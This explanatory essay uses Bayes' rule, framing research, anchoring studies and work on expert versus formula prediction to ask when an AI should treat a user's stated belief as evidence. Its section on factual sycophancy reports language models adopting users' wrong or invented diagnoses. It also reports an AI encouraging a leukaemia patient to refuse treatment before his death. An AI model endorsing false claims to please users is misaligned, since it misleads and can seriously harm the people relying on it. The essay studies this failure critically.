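# When an AI Should Treat a User's Framing as Evidence

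## What does it mean for a user's framing to carry information?

When people consult an AI system, the words they choose and the details they stress often reveal what they already think the answer is. A user's framing is the way they present a question or a case, and a user belief is what they think is true about it, whether stated or implied. Some user beliefs rest on facts that the AI has no other way of getting, and ignoring them makes its answer worse. Others are guesses, and moving the answer toward a guess usually makes it worse too. How far an answer should move depends partly on probability theory, which is well understood, and partly on how people and language models behave, which is less well understood.

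Suppose a doctor in an emergency department gives an AI the record of a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath. The record holds the patient's age, pulse, blood pressure, past illnesses and recent operations as structured data, meaning fixed fields that a formula can read. The doctor asks what to do next and adds, "I suspect a lung clot." A lung clot, or pulmonary embolism, is a clot that lodges in an artery of the lung. It can kill, and doctors find it hard to recognise because many less serious conditions have the same symptoms. Under 10% of the patients whom doctors evaluate for a clot turn out to have one, according to AHA/ACC (2026), the joint guideline of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology.

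Medicine already gives a doctor's suspicion formal weight. In the Wells score, a points system for estimating the chance of a clot before any scan, a doctor who thinks a clot is more likely than any other diagnosis adds 3 points. That is as many as for signs of a clot in the leg and twice as many as for a racing pulse. A total above 4 puts the patient in the "likely" group. The YEARS rule, another tool in the guideline, uses the doctor's suspicion to help set the cut-off for a blood test called D-dimer. The cut-off is 500 micrograms per litre if the patient has at least one of three warning signs, including the doctor's suspicion, and 1,000 if the patient has none. So for a patient with a result of 700 and no other warning sign, the doctor's suspicion determines whether a scan follows. A 2026 review, *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic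 Decision‐Making*, lists the subjective item as a notable limitation of the Wells score, since two doctors may judge the same patient differently.

### What the doctor's sentence can reveal

A doctor can say "I suspect a lung clot" for quite different reasons. In *I Can't Find Anything Wrong*, Barais, Morio and colleagues (2014) interviewed 28 French family doctors about how they come to suspect a clot, and heard a range of such reasons.

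Private information is what a person has observed or knows that the AI's inputs do not contain. Some doctors, for example, had noticed things that no record would contain. One, after forty years in the same practice, could tell from a patient's face that he was in trouble. Another had a patient who never complained, so a call from him was itself a warning.

Eighteen of the 28 described feeling that something was wrong but being unable to support this with objective arguments. "We feel things, but I can't explain them," one said. Expert intuition is a judgement like this, drawn from experience, whose grounds the expert cannot fully state. It may rest on private observations that the doctor never put into words, or on a pattern in the facts the record already lists, and the doctor may be unable to say which.

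A message can also show what the user wants. Barais and colleagues suggest that the family doctors cared more about catching a clot than about sparing a healthy patient a trip to hospital. A doctor with that priority may mention a clot because it is the one thing the answer must not miss, even without thinking it especially likely. The AI should then cover clots in its reply, but it has no reason to raise its estimate of how likely a clot is.

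The suspicion may also be a mere guess. One doctor still felt guilty about having failed to treat a patient many years earlier, and she now said of clots, "It always crosses my mind." If she thinks of clots with every patient, the fact that she thought of them with this one is not evidence about whether this patient has one.

The interviews cannot show how often these suspicions are right. Half of the doctors were in the sample because a patient they had sent to hospital turned out to have a clot, and the researchers left accuracy to later work. But the interviews show why the wording alone is a poor guide, because a doctor who has seen a patient's face change can type the same sentence as a doctor who thinks of clots every time.

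### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century theorem, fixes how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true set against the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The probability someone gives a claim before seeing a given piece of evidence is the prior. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

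odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the patient has a 10% chance of a clot based on the record alone. Suppose also that, among patients with this same record, doctors voice the suspicion in 60% of those who have a clot and 15% of those who do not. (These figures are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, so the doctor's voiced suspicion raises the odds of a clot from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

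One can check the result by counting heads. Of 1,000 patients with this record, 100 have a clot and 900 do not.

| | Clot | No clot | Share with a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor voices the suspicion | 60 | 135 | 31% |
| Doctor does not | 40 | 765 | 5% |
| All patients with this record | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The second row is easy to forget. If doctors who suspect a clot generally say so, a message that doesn't mention one is also evidence and should lower the estimate from 10% to 5%.

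Suppose instead that the doctor has not examined the patient, has read only the record that the AI has read, and suspects a clot because of it. Among patients with identical records, the doctor is no more likely to voice the suspicion about those who have a clot than about those who do not, because the doctor has no information that distinguishes them. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, the odds stay at 1 to 9, and the probability of a clot stays at 10%.

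However, the AI may have misread the record. If the true figure for patients like this one is 25%, a doctor who reads the same record better can correct the AI without adding any new facts about the patient. In that case, the AI should respond to the doctor's suspicion by rereading the record for what it missed. Multiplying 10% by some factor for the doctor's confidence would be wrong, because the error is in the prior.

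### Discarding evidence and counting it twice

An AI can misjudge the doctor's sentence in two opposite ways. It can treat a ratio of 4 as if it were 1, and report 10% when the evidence supports 31%. Its answer then ignores something the doctor saw and passed on in the only form available. Or it can treat a ratio of 1 as if it were 4, and report 31% when the evidence supports 10%. This second mistake is double counting, which means treating a belief as new evidence when it rests on facts already used. The doctor's suspicion came from the record, which the AI had already used to reach 10%.

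Double counting gets worse with repetition. Suppose the AI answers 31% and the doctor, with nothing new to report, says again that it looks like a clot. Multiplying the odds by 4 again raises the estimate to 64%, and doing the same after another repetition raises it to 88%. Even if a ratio of 4 was right for the first statement, the ratio for each repetition should be close to 1, because a doctor who has voiced a suspicion once is likely to voice it again whether or not the patient has a clot.

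An AI can also count the same opinion twice without anyone insisting on it. For example, the record might include a Wells score of 4.5, with 1.5 points for recent surgery and 3 for the doctor's opinion that a clot is the likeliest diagnosis. If the AI bases its estimate on that total and then raises the estimate because the doctor mentions suspecting a clot, it has counted the doctor's opinion twice.

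What prevents both errors is asking for the right ratio. It has to be conditional on what the AI already has:

P(suspicion | clot, this record) ÷ P(suspicion | no clot, this record)

The vertical bar means "given". Where this ratio differs from 1, the doctor's judgement carries added information, which is information about the outcome beyond what the AI already has. Private information is the most obvious source, but it doesn't always add information about the outcome. The doctor may know many things about the patient that are missing from the record and have no bearing on clots.

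The condition matters in practice because published likelihood ratios tend not to meet it. *Accuracy of physicians' intuitive risk estimation* (van Maanen, Martens and colleagues, 2023) pooled 16 studies in which doctors had recorded whether they thought a clot was the most likely diagnosis. Among the 20,770 patients, 28.8% of those whose doctors thought so had a clot, compared with 9.1% of the rest. Doctors suspected a clot in 74% of the patients who had one and 39% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. That ratio would raise a prior of 10% to roughly 17%.

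But the ratio of 1.9 is for someone who knows nothing else about the patient. An AI that has read the patient's record cannot simply multiply by 1.9, because part of that ratio reflects risk factors in the record that the AI has already taken into account. The doctors voiced suspicion more often about patients with known risk factors. Of the patients they suspected, 18.4% had recently had surgery or been immobile, compared with 12.6% of the others, and 16.8% had had an earlier clot, compared with 11.4%.

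The doctor's suspicion does seem to add information to the other items of the Wells score. When van Maanen and colleagues sorted patients by those items, the suspicion still went with two to three times the risk of a clot within each group, which is hard to explain if it only restated the items. But patients in the same group shared only one item, or a number of items, rather than a whole record. In some of the hospital studies, the doctors may also have known the D-dimer result before they gave their opinion, which would make the opinion look more informative than it was. The researchers did not run the formal test the question needs, an analysis of what the suspicion adds to the other items taken together. From these data, the conditional ratio is probably above 1, but we can't conclude that it is 4, or even 1.9.

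Human professionals make the same mistake when they weigh an AI's predictions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays, with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without predictions from an AI that had seen only the image. The history made the radiologists more accurate, measured against the pooled opinion of five specialists. A history can help because it contains information the image lacks. For example, a shadow on an X-ray may be pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely. The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although they were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

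Agarwal and colleagues account for this with Bayes' rule again, this time in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. The radiologist's log odds after hearing from the AI should equal the log odds from the radiologist's own information plus the log of the AI's likelihood ratio, where that ratio is conditional on what the radiologist already knows. In the version that best fits the data, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own view. They also treated the prediction and their own reading as independent, when both came largely from the same X-ray. Swapping the two parties gives the rule for an AI that hears a doctor's suspicion.

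### Factual sycophancy

In factual sycophancy, a language model endorses a false claim that it would otherwise reject, because the user seems to believe it. The user may state the belief or only imply it through framing or tone, in the first message or in a later objection.

In terms of the rule, the model gives the user's assertion a larger likelihood ratio than it warrants. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) describe sycophancy similarly in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, as a failure within the generally useful process by which models revise answers on new information. They also insist on judging a revision by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer proves correct. The doctor's suspicion in the example has a likelihood ratio of 4 even for the 135 patients in 195 who turn out to have no clot, and a baseless hunch is not evidence even when it happens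 to be right. Suggested answers can influence people in a similar way, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

Developers work against factual sycophancy because it can do serious harm and because ordinary training encourages it. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) begins with the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025, with an AI's encouragement, Riley came to believe that he had a rare complication that his oncologist's treatment would make worse. Two doctors whose study the AI had cited and misdescribed told his family that the AI was wrong. Riley still refused treatment, relented too late, and died of the cancer. Shapira and colleagues note that human raters tend to prefer answers that affirm them, so a model that learns from their ratings learns to agree. Users can't be relied on to notice the sycophancy, either. *A Rational Analysis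 of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which people's opinions became more extreme and more certain after they used agreeable models, and they rated those models as less biased.

Manoranjan and colleagues gave nine models 1,391 medical cases and had a simulated patient insist on a wrong diagnosis over three turns, without reporting any new symptom. The models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. The experimenters had chosen the patient's belief, so it could carry no information about the disease. The models could not know that, and real patients sometimes have grounds for what they believe, so a small shift in confidence might be defensible. But several models also adopted diseases that the experimenters had made up, and Gemma-3-27B did so in half of its conversations. No reasonable estimate of how strongly a patient's belief indicates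 a disease would justify that.

Careful definitions of sycophancy allow for evidence like the doctor's. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) counts a model as pandering when its support for a claim follows the user's apparent stance "beyond any new evidence the user has supplied", and notes that a patient who changes a belief on hearing a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic. To keep legitimate evidence out of its measurements, the paper uses claims on which users are very unlikely to know anything the model does not, and it excludes prompts that introduce new evidence. This is sound practice for measuring sycophancy, but a model could score perfectly on such a test by never changing its answer in response to the user's framing. Such a model would tell the doctor 10% whether the suspicion came from reading the record or from seeing the patient.

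## How does an informative framing differ from an anchor?

A doctor who writes "I suspect a lung clot" states a belief outright, but often a belief shows only in the choice of words. The standard theory of rational choice holds that two logically equivalent descriptions must lead to the same decision, a principle called description invariance or extensionality. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true exactly when the other is, as with "20% of patients die" and "80% of patients survive".

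People break this principle easily. Fisher (2020), in *Framing Effects and Context in Language Comprehension*, recounts the best-known case, an experiment published in 1981 by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants imagined a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the certain option. Another group chose between the same two options described in terms of deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die. In that group, 78% preferred the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that no single theory could describe both how people choose and how they ought to choose.

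### Half full and half empty

The classical argument leaves out the speaker. People usually learn a fact from someone who chose one sentence over others that were equally true, and that choice may depend on something the listener would like to know.

Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson tested this in 2003 with glasses of water. *Meaning and framing* (Fisher, 2020) describes the experiment in detail. Participants read that Mary left a glass on her kitchen table and came back to find its contents had changed. Each of six groups then read a different description of the glass by Mary, such as "half full" or "half empty", and chose whether it had more likely been full or empty before. The percentages are the share of each group who thought the glass had been full.

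| Water in the glass now | Mary describes how full it is | Mary describes how empty it is |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 35% | 94% |
| One half | 50% | 80% |
| Three quarters | 56% | 79% |

In each row, Mary reports the same amount of water, but participants drew different conclusions about the past. The difference in the last row was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

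These inferences are sound only if speakers choose their words this way. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, gave 200 Japanese respondents the speaker's task of choosing the more natural description of a 500 ml glass that now held 250 ml. When the glass had started empty, 40% chose "half full", compared with 21% when it had started full.

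Suppose a listener thinks the glass was equally likely to have started empty or full. By Bayes' rule, those figures mean that hearing "half full" should raise the probability of an empty start from 50% to 66% (a likelihood ratio of 40/21, about 1.9). Hearing "half empty" should raise the probability of a full start only to 57% (a ratio of 79/60, about 1.3). "Half full" is stronger evidence here because fewer of these speakers use it without a reason. McKenzie and Nelson's listeners showed the opposite pattern. "Half full" left them evenly split, while "half empty" moved them to 80% in favour of a full start. Fisher suggests this is probably because "empty" is the less neutral word. So the strength of a phrase as evidence can depend on which population of speakers uses it.

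The pattern found with water also appears with dice. Sher and McKenzie's *Framing effects and rationality* reports an experiment in which participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had the reverse. When black and white had each come up three times, 83% of those with a mostly white die said that black had come up three times out of six, compared with 36% of those with a mostly black die. Speakers tend to mention whatever has exceeded the reference point, the level they started from or expected.

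Listeners pick this up without trying. In another of their experiments, participants were given a full glass of water and an empty one, and were asked to pour water from one to the other and then set out either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". They set out the originally full glass more often when asked for a half-empty one. Questionnaires afterwards showed that they did not realise the experiment was about how they interpreted the phrase.

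### Information equivalence

In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) drew a stricter condition from results like these. Two descriptions are information equivalent when a listener can't infer anything relevant to the decision from which one the speaker chose. Rationality requires the same decision under both descriptions only when they are information equivalent.

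The formal argument takes one line. Let C be some fact that matters to the listener's choice, and let the speaker choose between two descriptions, "A" and "B". If the speaker is more likely to say "A" when C holds than when it does not, then C is more probable after "A" than after "B":

if P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

Even when "A" and "B" are logically equivalent, a speaker's having said "A" is not logically equivalent to the speaker's having said "B", and what the participant learns is that the speaker said one of them. The older principle seemed compelling because anything that follows from a statement also follows from its logical equivalents, but that reasoning would apply only if experimenters could give participants the fact itself without anyone stating it.

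A doctor may tell a patient considering heart surgery either that 90% of patients are alive after five years or that 10% are dead. Gigerenzer (2015) points out in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* that neither figure is enough for a decision, because the patient also needs the survival rate without surgery. The doctor's wording offers a clue to that rate. When McKenzie and Nelson told participants that fewer patients survived without the treatment, 80 to 94% described the treatment by its survival rate. Fewer did so when told that more patients survived without it. A doctor who talks about survival is therefore more likely to be describing an operation that helps.

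Wording can also imply a recommendation. Sher and McKenzie had participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or incompetent, with the same success rate in both versions. Participants were much more likely to describe the team by its successes when it was brilliant than when it was incompetent.

All this justifies the direction in which listeners move, but it doesn't show that they move by the right amount. Sher and McKenzie claim only that the leaked information justifies the usual shifts qualitatively. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a rival explanation beside the pragmatic one: "75% lean" beef evokes better associations than "25% fat" beef. Both explanations can be true of the same listener. Fisher cites a 2017 experiment suggesting that people are less swayed by "made 60% of his shots" versus "missed 40%" when they already know how other basketball players perform.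 This is evidence for the informational account, because knowing the average should make little difference if the wording mattered only through its associations.

The case is weaker for the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full description of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the options to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A listener can therefore infer something about the speaker's preference from how the certain option is worded. But participants tended to describe the gamble by both its good and its bad outcome, unlike the original problem. Sher and McKenzie leave open how much of the preference reversal leaked information can explain.

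A framing is primarily evidence about the speaker, and it is evidence about the world only to the extent that the world shaped what the speaker had in mind. Honda and colleagues showed participants a picture of a nearly empty or nearly full glass and asked them to estimate its contents. The participants then saw a picture of a half-filled glass and chose a description. Of those who had first seen the nearly empty glass, 52% chose "half full", compared with 33% of the others, and nobody mentioned the first picture as a reason. Some may have thought both pictures showed the same glass, so the researchers ran further versions, one with liquid of a different colour, and concluded that the effect is robust. Here the description reveals the speaker's reference point, but that reference point came from an unrelated picture, so a listener who inferred something about the second glass's history would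 be misled.

### Framing effects without new information

In *Against extensionality*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2022) makes the bolder claim that framing can rationally change a choice even for someone who learns nothing from it and knows that both descriptions fit the same outcome. His example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before his becalmed fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

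Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. He argues that preferences rest on reasons, and that a description highlights some reasons and obscures others. Someone facing a complicated decision should take all the relevant reasons into account, and so should consider it under more than one description. If the reasons then conflict, the resulting preferences come from good deliberation. He finds the same structure in self-control. In a 1975 experiment, children who thought of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" held out for a larger reward for 13 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes for children who thought of them as "yummy and chewy".

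Joe Lau's reply is the hardest to answer. In *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, Lau reads Agamemnon's two preferences as holding only when all else is equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can choose tea over a watery, overpriced coffee without contradicting that preference. Similarly, Agamemnon can prefer failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, all else being equal, and still have one overall verdict on the act in front of him, whatever he calls it. Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, makes the related point that Agamemnon knows the two descriptions refer to the same outcome, which undermines the idea that his preferences concern only the outcome as described.

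Lau's reading works if Agamemnon has an overall verdict to reach. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, doubt that people always have one. Someone torn between two values may have no settled ranking of the options, so a choice that varies with the description need not be a mistake. This preserves much of Bermúdez's conclusion without requiring anyone to give the same outcome two different ranks.

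The dispute concerns what people value, so it does not justify changing a factual estimate. Whether a patient has a clot does not depend on how the case is described. Bermúdez's argument applies to the part of an answer that depends on priorities, such as whether missing a clot would be worse than ordering a needless scan.

### Numbers from a wheel

Research on anchoring began with a number that could carry no information about the answer. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

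One explanation comes from ordinary conversation, where, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, listeners expect speakers to say what is relevant. Someone who asks "Is it more or less than 65%?" usually has a reason for picking 65, so it makes sense for a listener who knows little about the subject to treat the number as a hint. Sher and McKenzie similarly criticize framing research, saying that experimenters may have thought of their materials as implanted bits of knowledge when participants were hearing from a speaker.

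People who saw the number come from a wheel had no reason to take it as a hint, but their estimates moved anyway. Habit may explain some of this, if people keep treating numbers as relevant after they have lost the reason to. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and stop adjusting too soon. Other psychologists have proposed that comparing the answer with 65 brings to mind facts that would fit a high answer. In both of the last two explanations, the number changes the estimate without serving as evidence for it.

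Experiments that vary how relevant the number is have given mixed results. *Sentencing under Uncertainty* (Englich and Mussweiler, 2001) found that a suggested sentence influenced legal decisions regardless of how relevant it seemed. *When Relevance Matters* (Glöckner and Englich, 2015) found that relevant anchors can have larger effects than irrelevant ones. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an openly random price, and the price had no detectable effect on how much they then wanted for it. Across these studies, a number's source sometimes mattered, so its effect isn't purely mechanical, but seemingly irrelevant numbers could still influence people, so they don't use numbers only as hints.

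### How much of a shift is anchoring?

The two literatures fit together once one separates the influence a suggestion has from the influence it deserves:

observed shift = shift the evidence warrants + excess

The excess is anchoring. A suggestion can therefore inform and anchor the same person at once.

For numerical estimates there is a simple formula for the warranted part. Suppose a person's own estimate and the suggestion are both right on average, and their errors are independent. The most accurate weighted average then gives the suggestion this weight:

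weight on the suggestion = own error variance ÷ (own error variance + suggestion's error variance)

How far a person should move from their own estimate toward a suggestion depends on the reliability of each, measured by error variance (the average squared error). If the two are equally reliable, the person should move halfway. The less reliable the suggestion is, the less they should move.

A random number gives no reason to change an estimate, so any shift it causes is anchoring. In the wheel experiment, the two numbers were 55 points apart and the median estimates were 20 points apart, so the estimates moved by 36% of the difference between the numbers.

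A seller's asking price is a harder case because it can be both evidence and an anchor. Suppose an appraiser values a house at $300,000 before learning that the seller wants $352,000, and sellers in the area usually ask 10% more than their houses fetch. The asking price then suggests a value of $320,000. If that figure is as reliable as the appraiser's own and independent of it, the best estimate is the average, $310,000. If the appraiser answers $325,000 instead, the evidence justifies only $10,000 of the $25,000 increase, and the other $15,000 is anchoring. If the seller based the price on the same recent sales that the appraiser had already studied, even the $10,000 increase would count that evidence twice.

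Northcraft and Neale (1987) tested a version of this case in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*. Estate agents toured a real house and received packets of information that were identical except for the listing price. Their average appraisal was $67,811 with a listing price of $65,900 and $75,190 with a listing price of $83,900, a rise equal to 41% of the difference in listing price. The experimenters had set the prices themselves, so the difference carried no information about the house. But the agents could not know that, and in an ordinary sale a listing price reflects some knowledge of the property. Given what the agents knew, part of the rise may have been warranted. How much depends on how well listing prices in that market predicted value beyond what an agent could see on a tour.

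An engineer's first estimate can fall anywhere between these cases. Suppose a pump's maintenance file supports a repair estimate of four weeks, and the engineer estimates ten. If the engineer has opened the pump and found corrosion not recorded in the file, the best estimate might be nine weeks. If the engineer has read only the file and picked a round number to fill in a planning form, the best estimate may still be four. The engineer's later estimates also need care, because the engineer may anchor on their own first figure and stay near ten.

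Suppose a planner who began at four weeks hears "ten" and answers seven. The planner has moved two weeks too little if the engineer had inspected the pump, and three weeks too far if not. The starting point, the suggestion and the answer are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the shift alone which one occurred. The shift gives us only the sum of the two unknowns on the right of the equation above.

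Even a shift of the right size proves little about whether someone judged how informative the number was. Someone who moves 40% of the way toward any number will look well calibrated when the number deserves a weight of 40%, but will move just as far toward a number from a wheel. The 36% and 41% figures in the two experiments come from different tasks and different people, so their closeness may be a coincidence. But they show that responses to a worthless number and to a normally useful one can look similar.

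A more informative test is to keep the number fixed and change its source. If a planner adjusts an estimate as much for a number drawn from a hat as for one from an engineer who has inspected the pump, the planner is not weighing the source. If the planner adjusts more for the engineer's number, the source matters, but the extra adjustment could still be too large or too small. Judging its size requires a record of how often the engineer's estimates proved right when the file alone supported a different estimate.

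## When do experts predict something a formula misses?

Researchers have been checking experts' predictions against outcomes since the 1920s, beginning with parole. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners in Illinois 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and work history, and added up the points. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared the score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists.

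| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

Adding up points matched or slightly beat the better psychiatrist in each column. It also gave an answer for every man, while the psychiatrists called some cases uncertain.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 comparisons of experts and formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person combines the information in their head, while in statistical prediction a fixed rule combines it, based on how often things happened in the past. The rules were more accurate in almost every study, although the clinicians usually had more information. By 1989, when Meehl reviewed the evidence again with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in *Clinical versus Actuarial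 Judgment*, there were nearly 100 comparisons. The statistical method had done at least as well as the experts in virtually all of them.

The best-known count is a 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, which covered 136 comparisons in medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly better in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and the human was clearly better in 6%. In a later analysis of 48 predictions, which Recht also reports, the shares were 52%, 38% and 10%.

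These contests show whether the expert or the formula predicts better alone, but they don't show whether the expert knows something the formula misses. Two equally accurate predictors can make mistakes on different people, so each could correct some of the other's errors. Even an expert who is less accurate than the formula overall may be right in some of the cases where they disagree. The override studies described below come closer to testing this, because the expert sees the formula's prediction before deciding whether to depart from it.

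### Why formulas are hard to beat

One reason a formula can predict better than an expert is that it always reaches the same conclusion about the same case, while people often don't. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula to imitate each clinician's judgements, using the weights the clinician seemed to give to 11 test scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula's weights came from the clinician, so the clinicians probably did worse because they applied those weights inconsistently.

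A small calculation shows why unevenness costs accuracy. Return to the 1,000 patients with identical records, of whom 100 have a lung clot. A common way to grade probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the patient has a clot and 0 if not. Lower is better. If a share q of the patients have a clot and the forecaster gives all of them the probability p, the average score is

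q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is unavoidable for anyone who has only the record. The second is zero when p equals q, so the best forecast is the rate among similar patients. Someone who says 10% every time scores 0.09. A doctor who says 0% for half the patients and 20% for the other half, based on impressions unrelated to clots, also averages 10% but scores 0.10.

Recht generalises this argument to explain why Meehl's result is true almost by definition. If predictions are graded on average over many cases, and everyone with the same data must get the same prediction, then the best prediction depends only on how often the event happens among people with that data, and statistical methods estimate such rates.

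A formula must give people with the same data the same prediction, which leaves experts one way to do better. They can distinguish between people whom the formula treats as identical. The doctor in the first section suspected a clot in 195 of the 1,000 patients, and 31% of those had one, compared with 5% of the rest. Forecasts of 31% and 5% for the two groups would score about 0.08, which is better than anyone could do from the record alone.

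Formulas also weigh the evidence better. Meehl blamed much of the clinicians' inaccuracy on their neglect of base rates, meaning how common an outcome is before anyone looks at the individual. Irrelevant details also distract people. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the example of baseball scouts, who had plenty of chances to learn which players would succeed but let a player's looks influence them too much.

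None of this guarantees that a particular formula predicts well. As Recht points out, it may use uninformative data, or too few or too many facts about each case. Its accuracy also depends on the future resembling the past. Technology companies retrain their prediction systems constantly for this reason, but medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades after they have stopped working well.

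### Broken legs, real and imagined

Meehl himself gave the classic example of when to overrule a formula. In it, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table and predict that he will stay home.

The broken leg is unusually powerful private information. It almost settles the question by itself, and it is so rare that a table of past Fridays may contain no example of it. A neighbour with no special expertise could correct the table's prediction after seeing the professor on crutches.

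Most reasons for making an exception are weaker than that. A 90% chance that the professor goes to the cinema is odds of 9 to 1. To make staying home the better bet, a new fact must be more than nine times as common on Fridays when he stays home as on Fridays when he goes out. Suppose a cold is three times as common on Fridays when he stays home. By Bayes' rule, a cold lowers the odds from 9:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%, so the best yes-or-no prediction is still that he goes.

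Real exceptions are also so rare that an observer can catch nearly all of them and still make more mistakes than the table. Suppose that in 1,000 Fridays the professor has a broken leg on 10 and always stays home. On the other 990 he goes to the cinema 90% of the time. An observer spots 9 of the 10 broken legs, but also mistakenly sees a decisive reason to stay home on 5% of the ordinary Fridays, or about 50. The observer therefore overrules the table about 59 times. Nine of those overrides are right because of the leg, and about five more are right by luck, because the professor happened to stay home. The other 45 are wrong, so the observer makes about 31 more mistakes than the table. To break even, the observer could raise only about 11 false alarms on the 990 ordinary Fridays.

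Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that real experts behave like this observer. When free to depart from the formula, they find too many exceptions, and more of their corrections are wrong than right. This can happen because every case has some unusual detail, and an expert can usually tell a plausible story about why it matters. Confidence is a poor safeguard because, according to Kahneman and Klein, it often reflects how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is. A person can therefore become very sure from several weak facts that all repeat the same thing.

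Meehl proposed treating an expert's sense that "this one is different" as more data. If a clinician feels surer than usual, someone should check how often the clinician was right when feeling that way before. Meehl's book ends with the line "always the actuary will have the final word," which is harsher than his position. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions and for much of the observation that produces the data.

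### Conditions for trustworthy intuition

Someone who has seen the professor's crutches can give the reason for overriding the formula. Expert intuition is harder to assess because the expert can't fully say what it rests on. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein approached it from opposite sides and expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgement. As a young officer in the Israeli army, he had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew who would do well. That feeling persisted even after feedback from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. Klein had studied fire crew commanders, who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options.

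They agreed that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues about what will happen, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice and good feedback. On their account, intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation calls up something stored in the expert's memory, and that memory supplies the answer, much as a child recognises a dog without being able to list what makes it one.

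An experienced firefighter usually meets both conditions. A building that is about to collapse is likely to show early signs, and a commander has had years of fires in which to learn them. The commanders Klein studied typically thought of one course of action, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they saw a problem. But experience did not prepare firefighters for a skyscraper whose heat shielding had been unexpectedly damaged, because they had never had a chance to learn how such a building behaves.

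Stock picking fails the first condition, because if public information reliably showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Decades of practice can make stock pickers more confident, but can't teach them a pattern that doesn't exist. Long-range political forecasting also fails this condition, and Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts in it predicted no better than untrained newspaper readers.

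Weather forecasters do well at routine forecasts of temperature and rain, which they make every day and can check the next, but worse at forecasting hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and think it is the rule in most professions. A job title is therefore weak evidence about a given judgement, because the same person can be skilled at one part of the job and no better than a novice at another.

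Feedback can also mislead experts. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on the ward would develop typhoid, and who checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue. The hunches kept coming true, and over time the physician became completely confident in them. But the physician had no skill at predicting typhoid. The patients fell ill because the physician did not wash between examinations and was spreading the disease.

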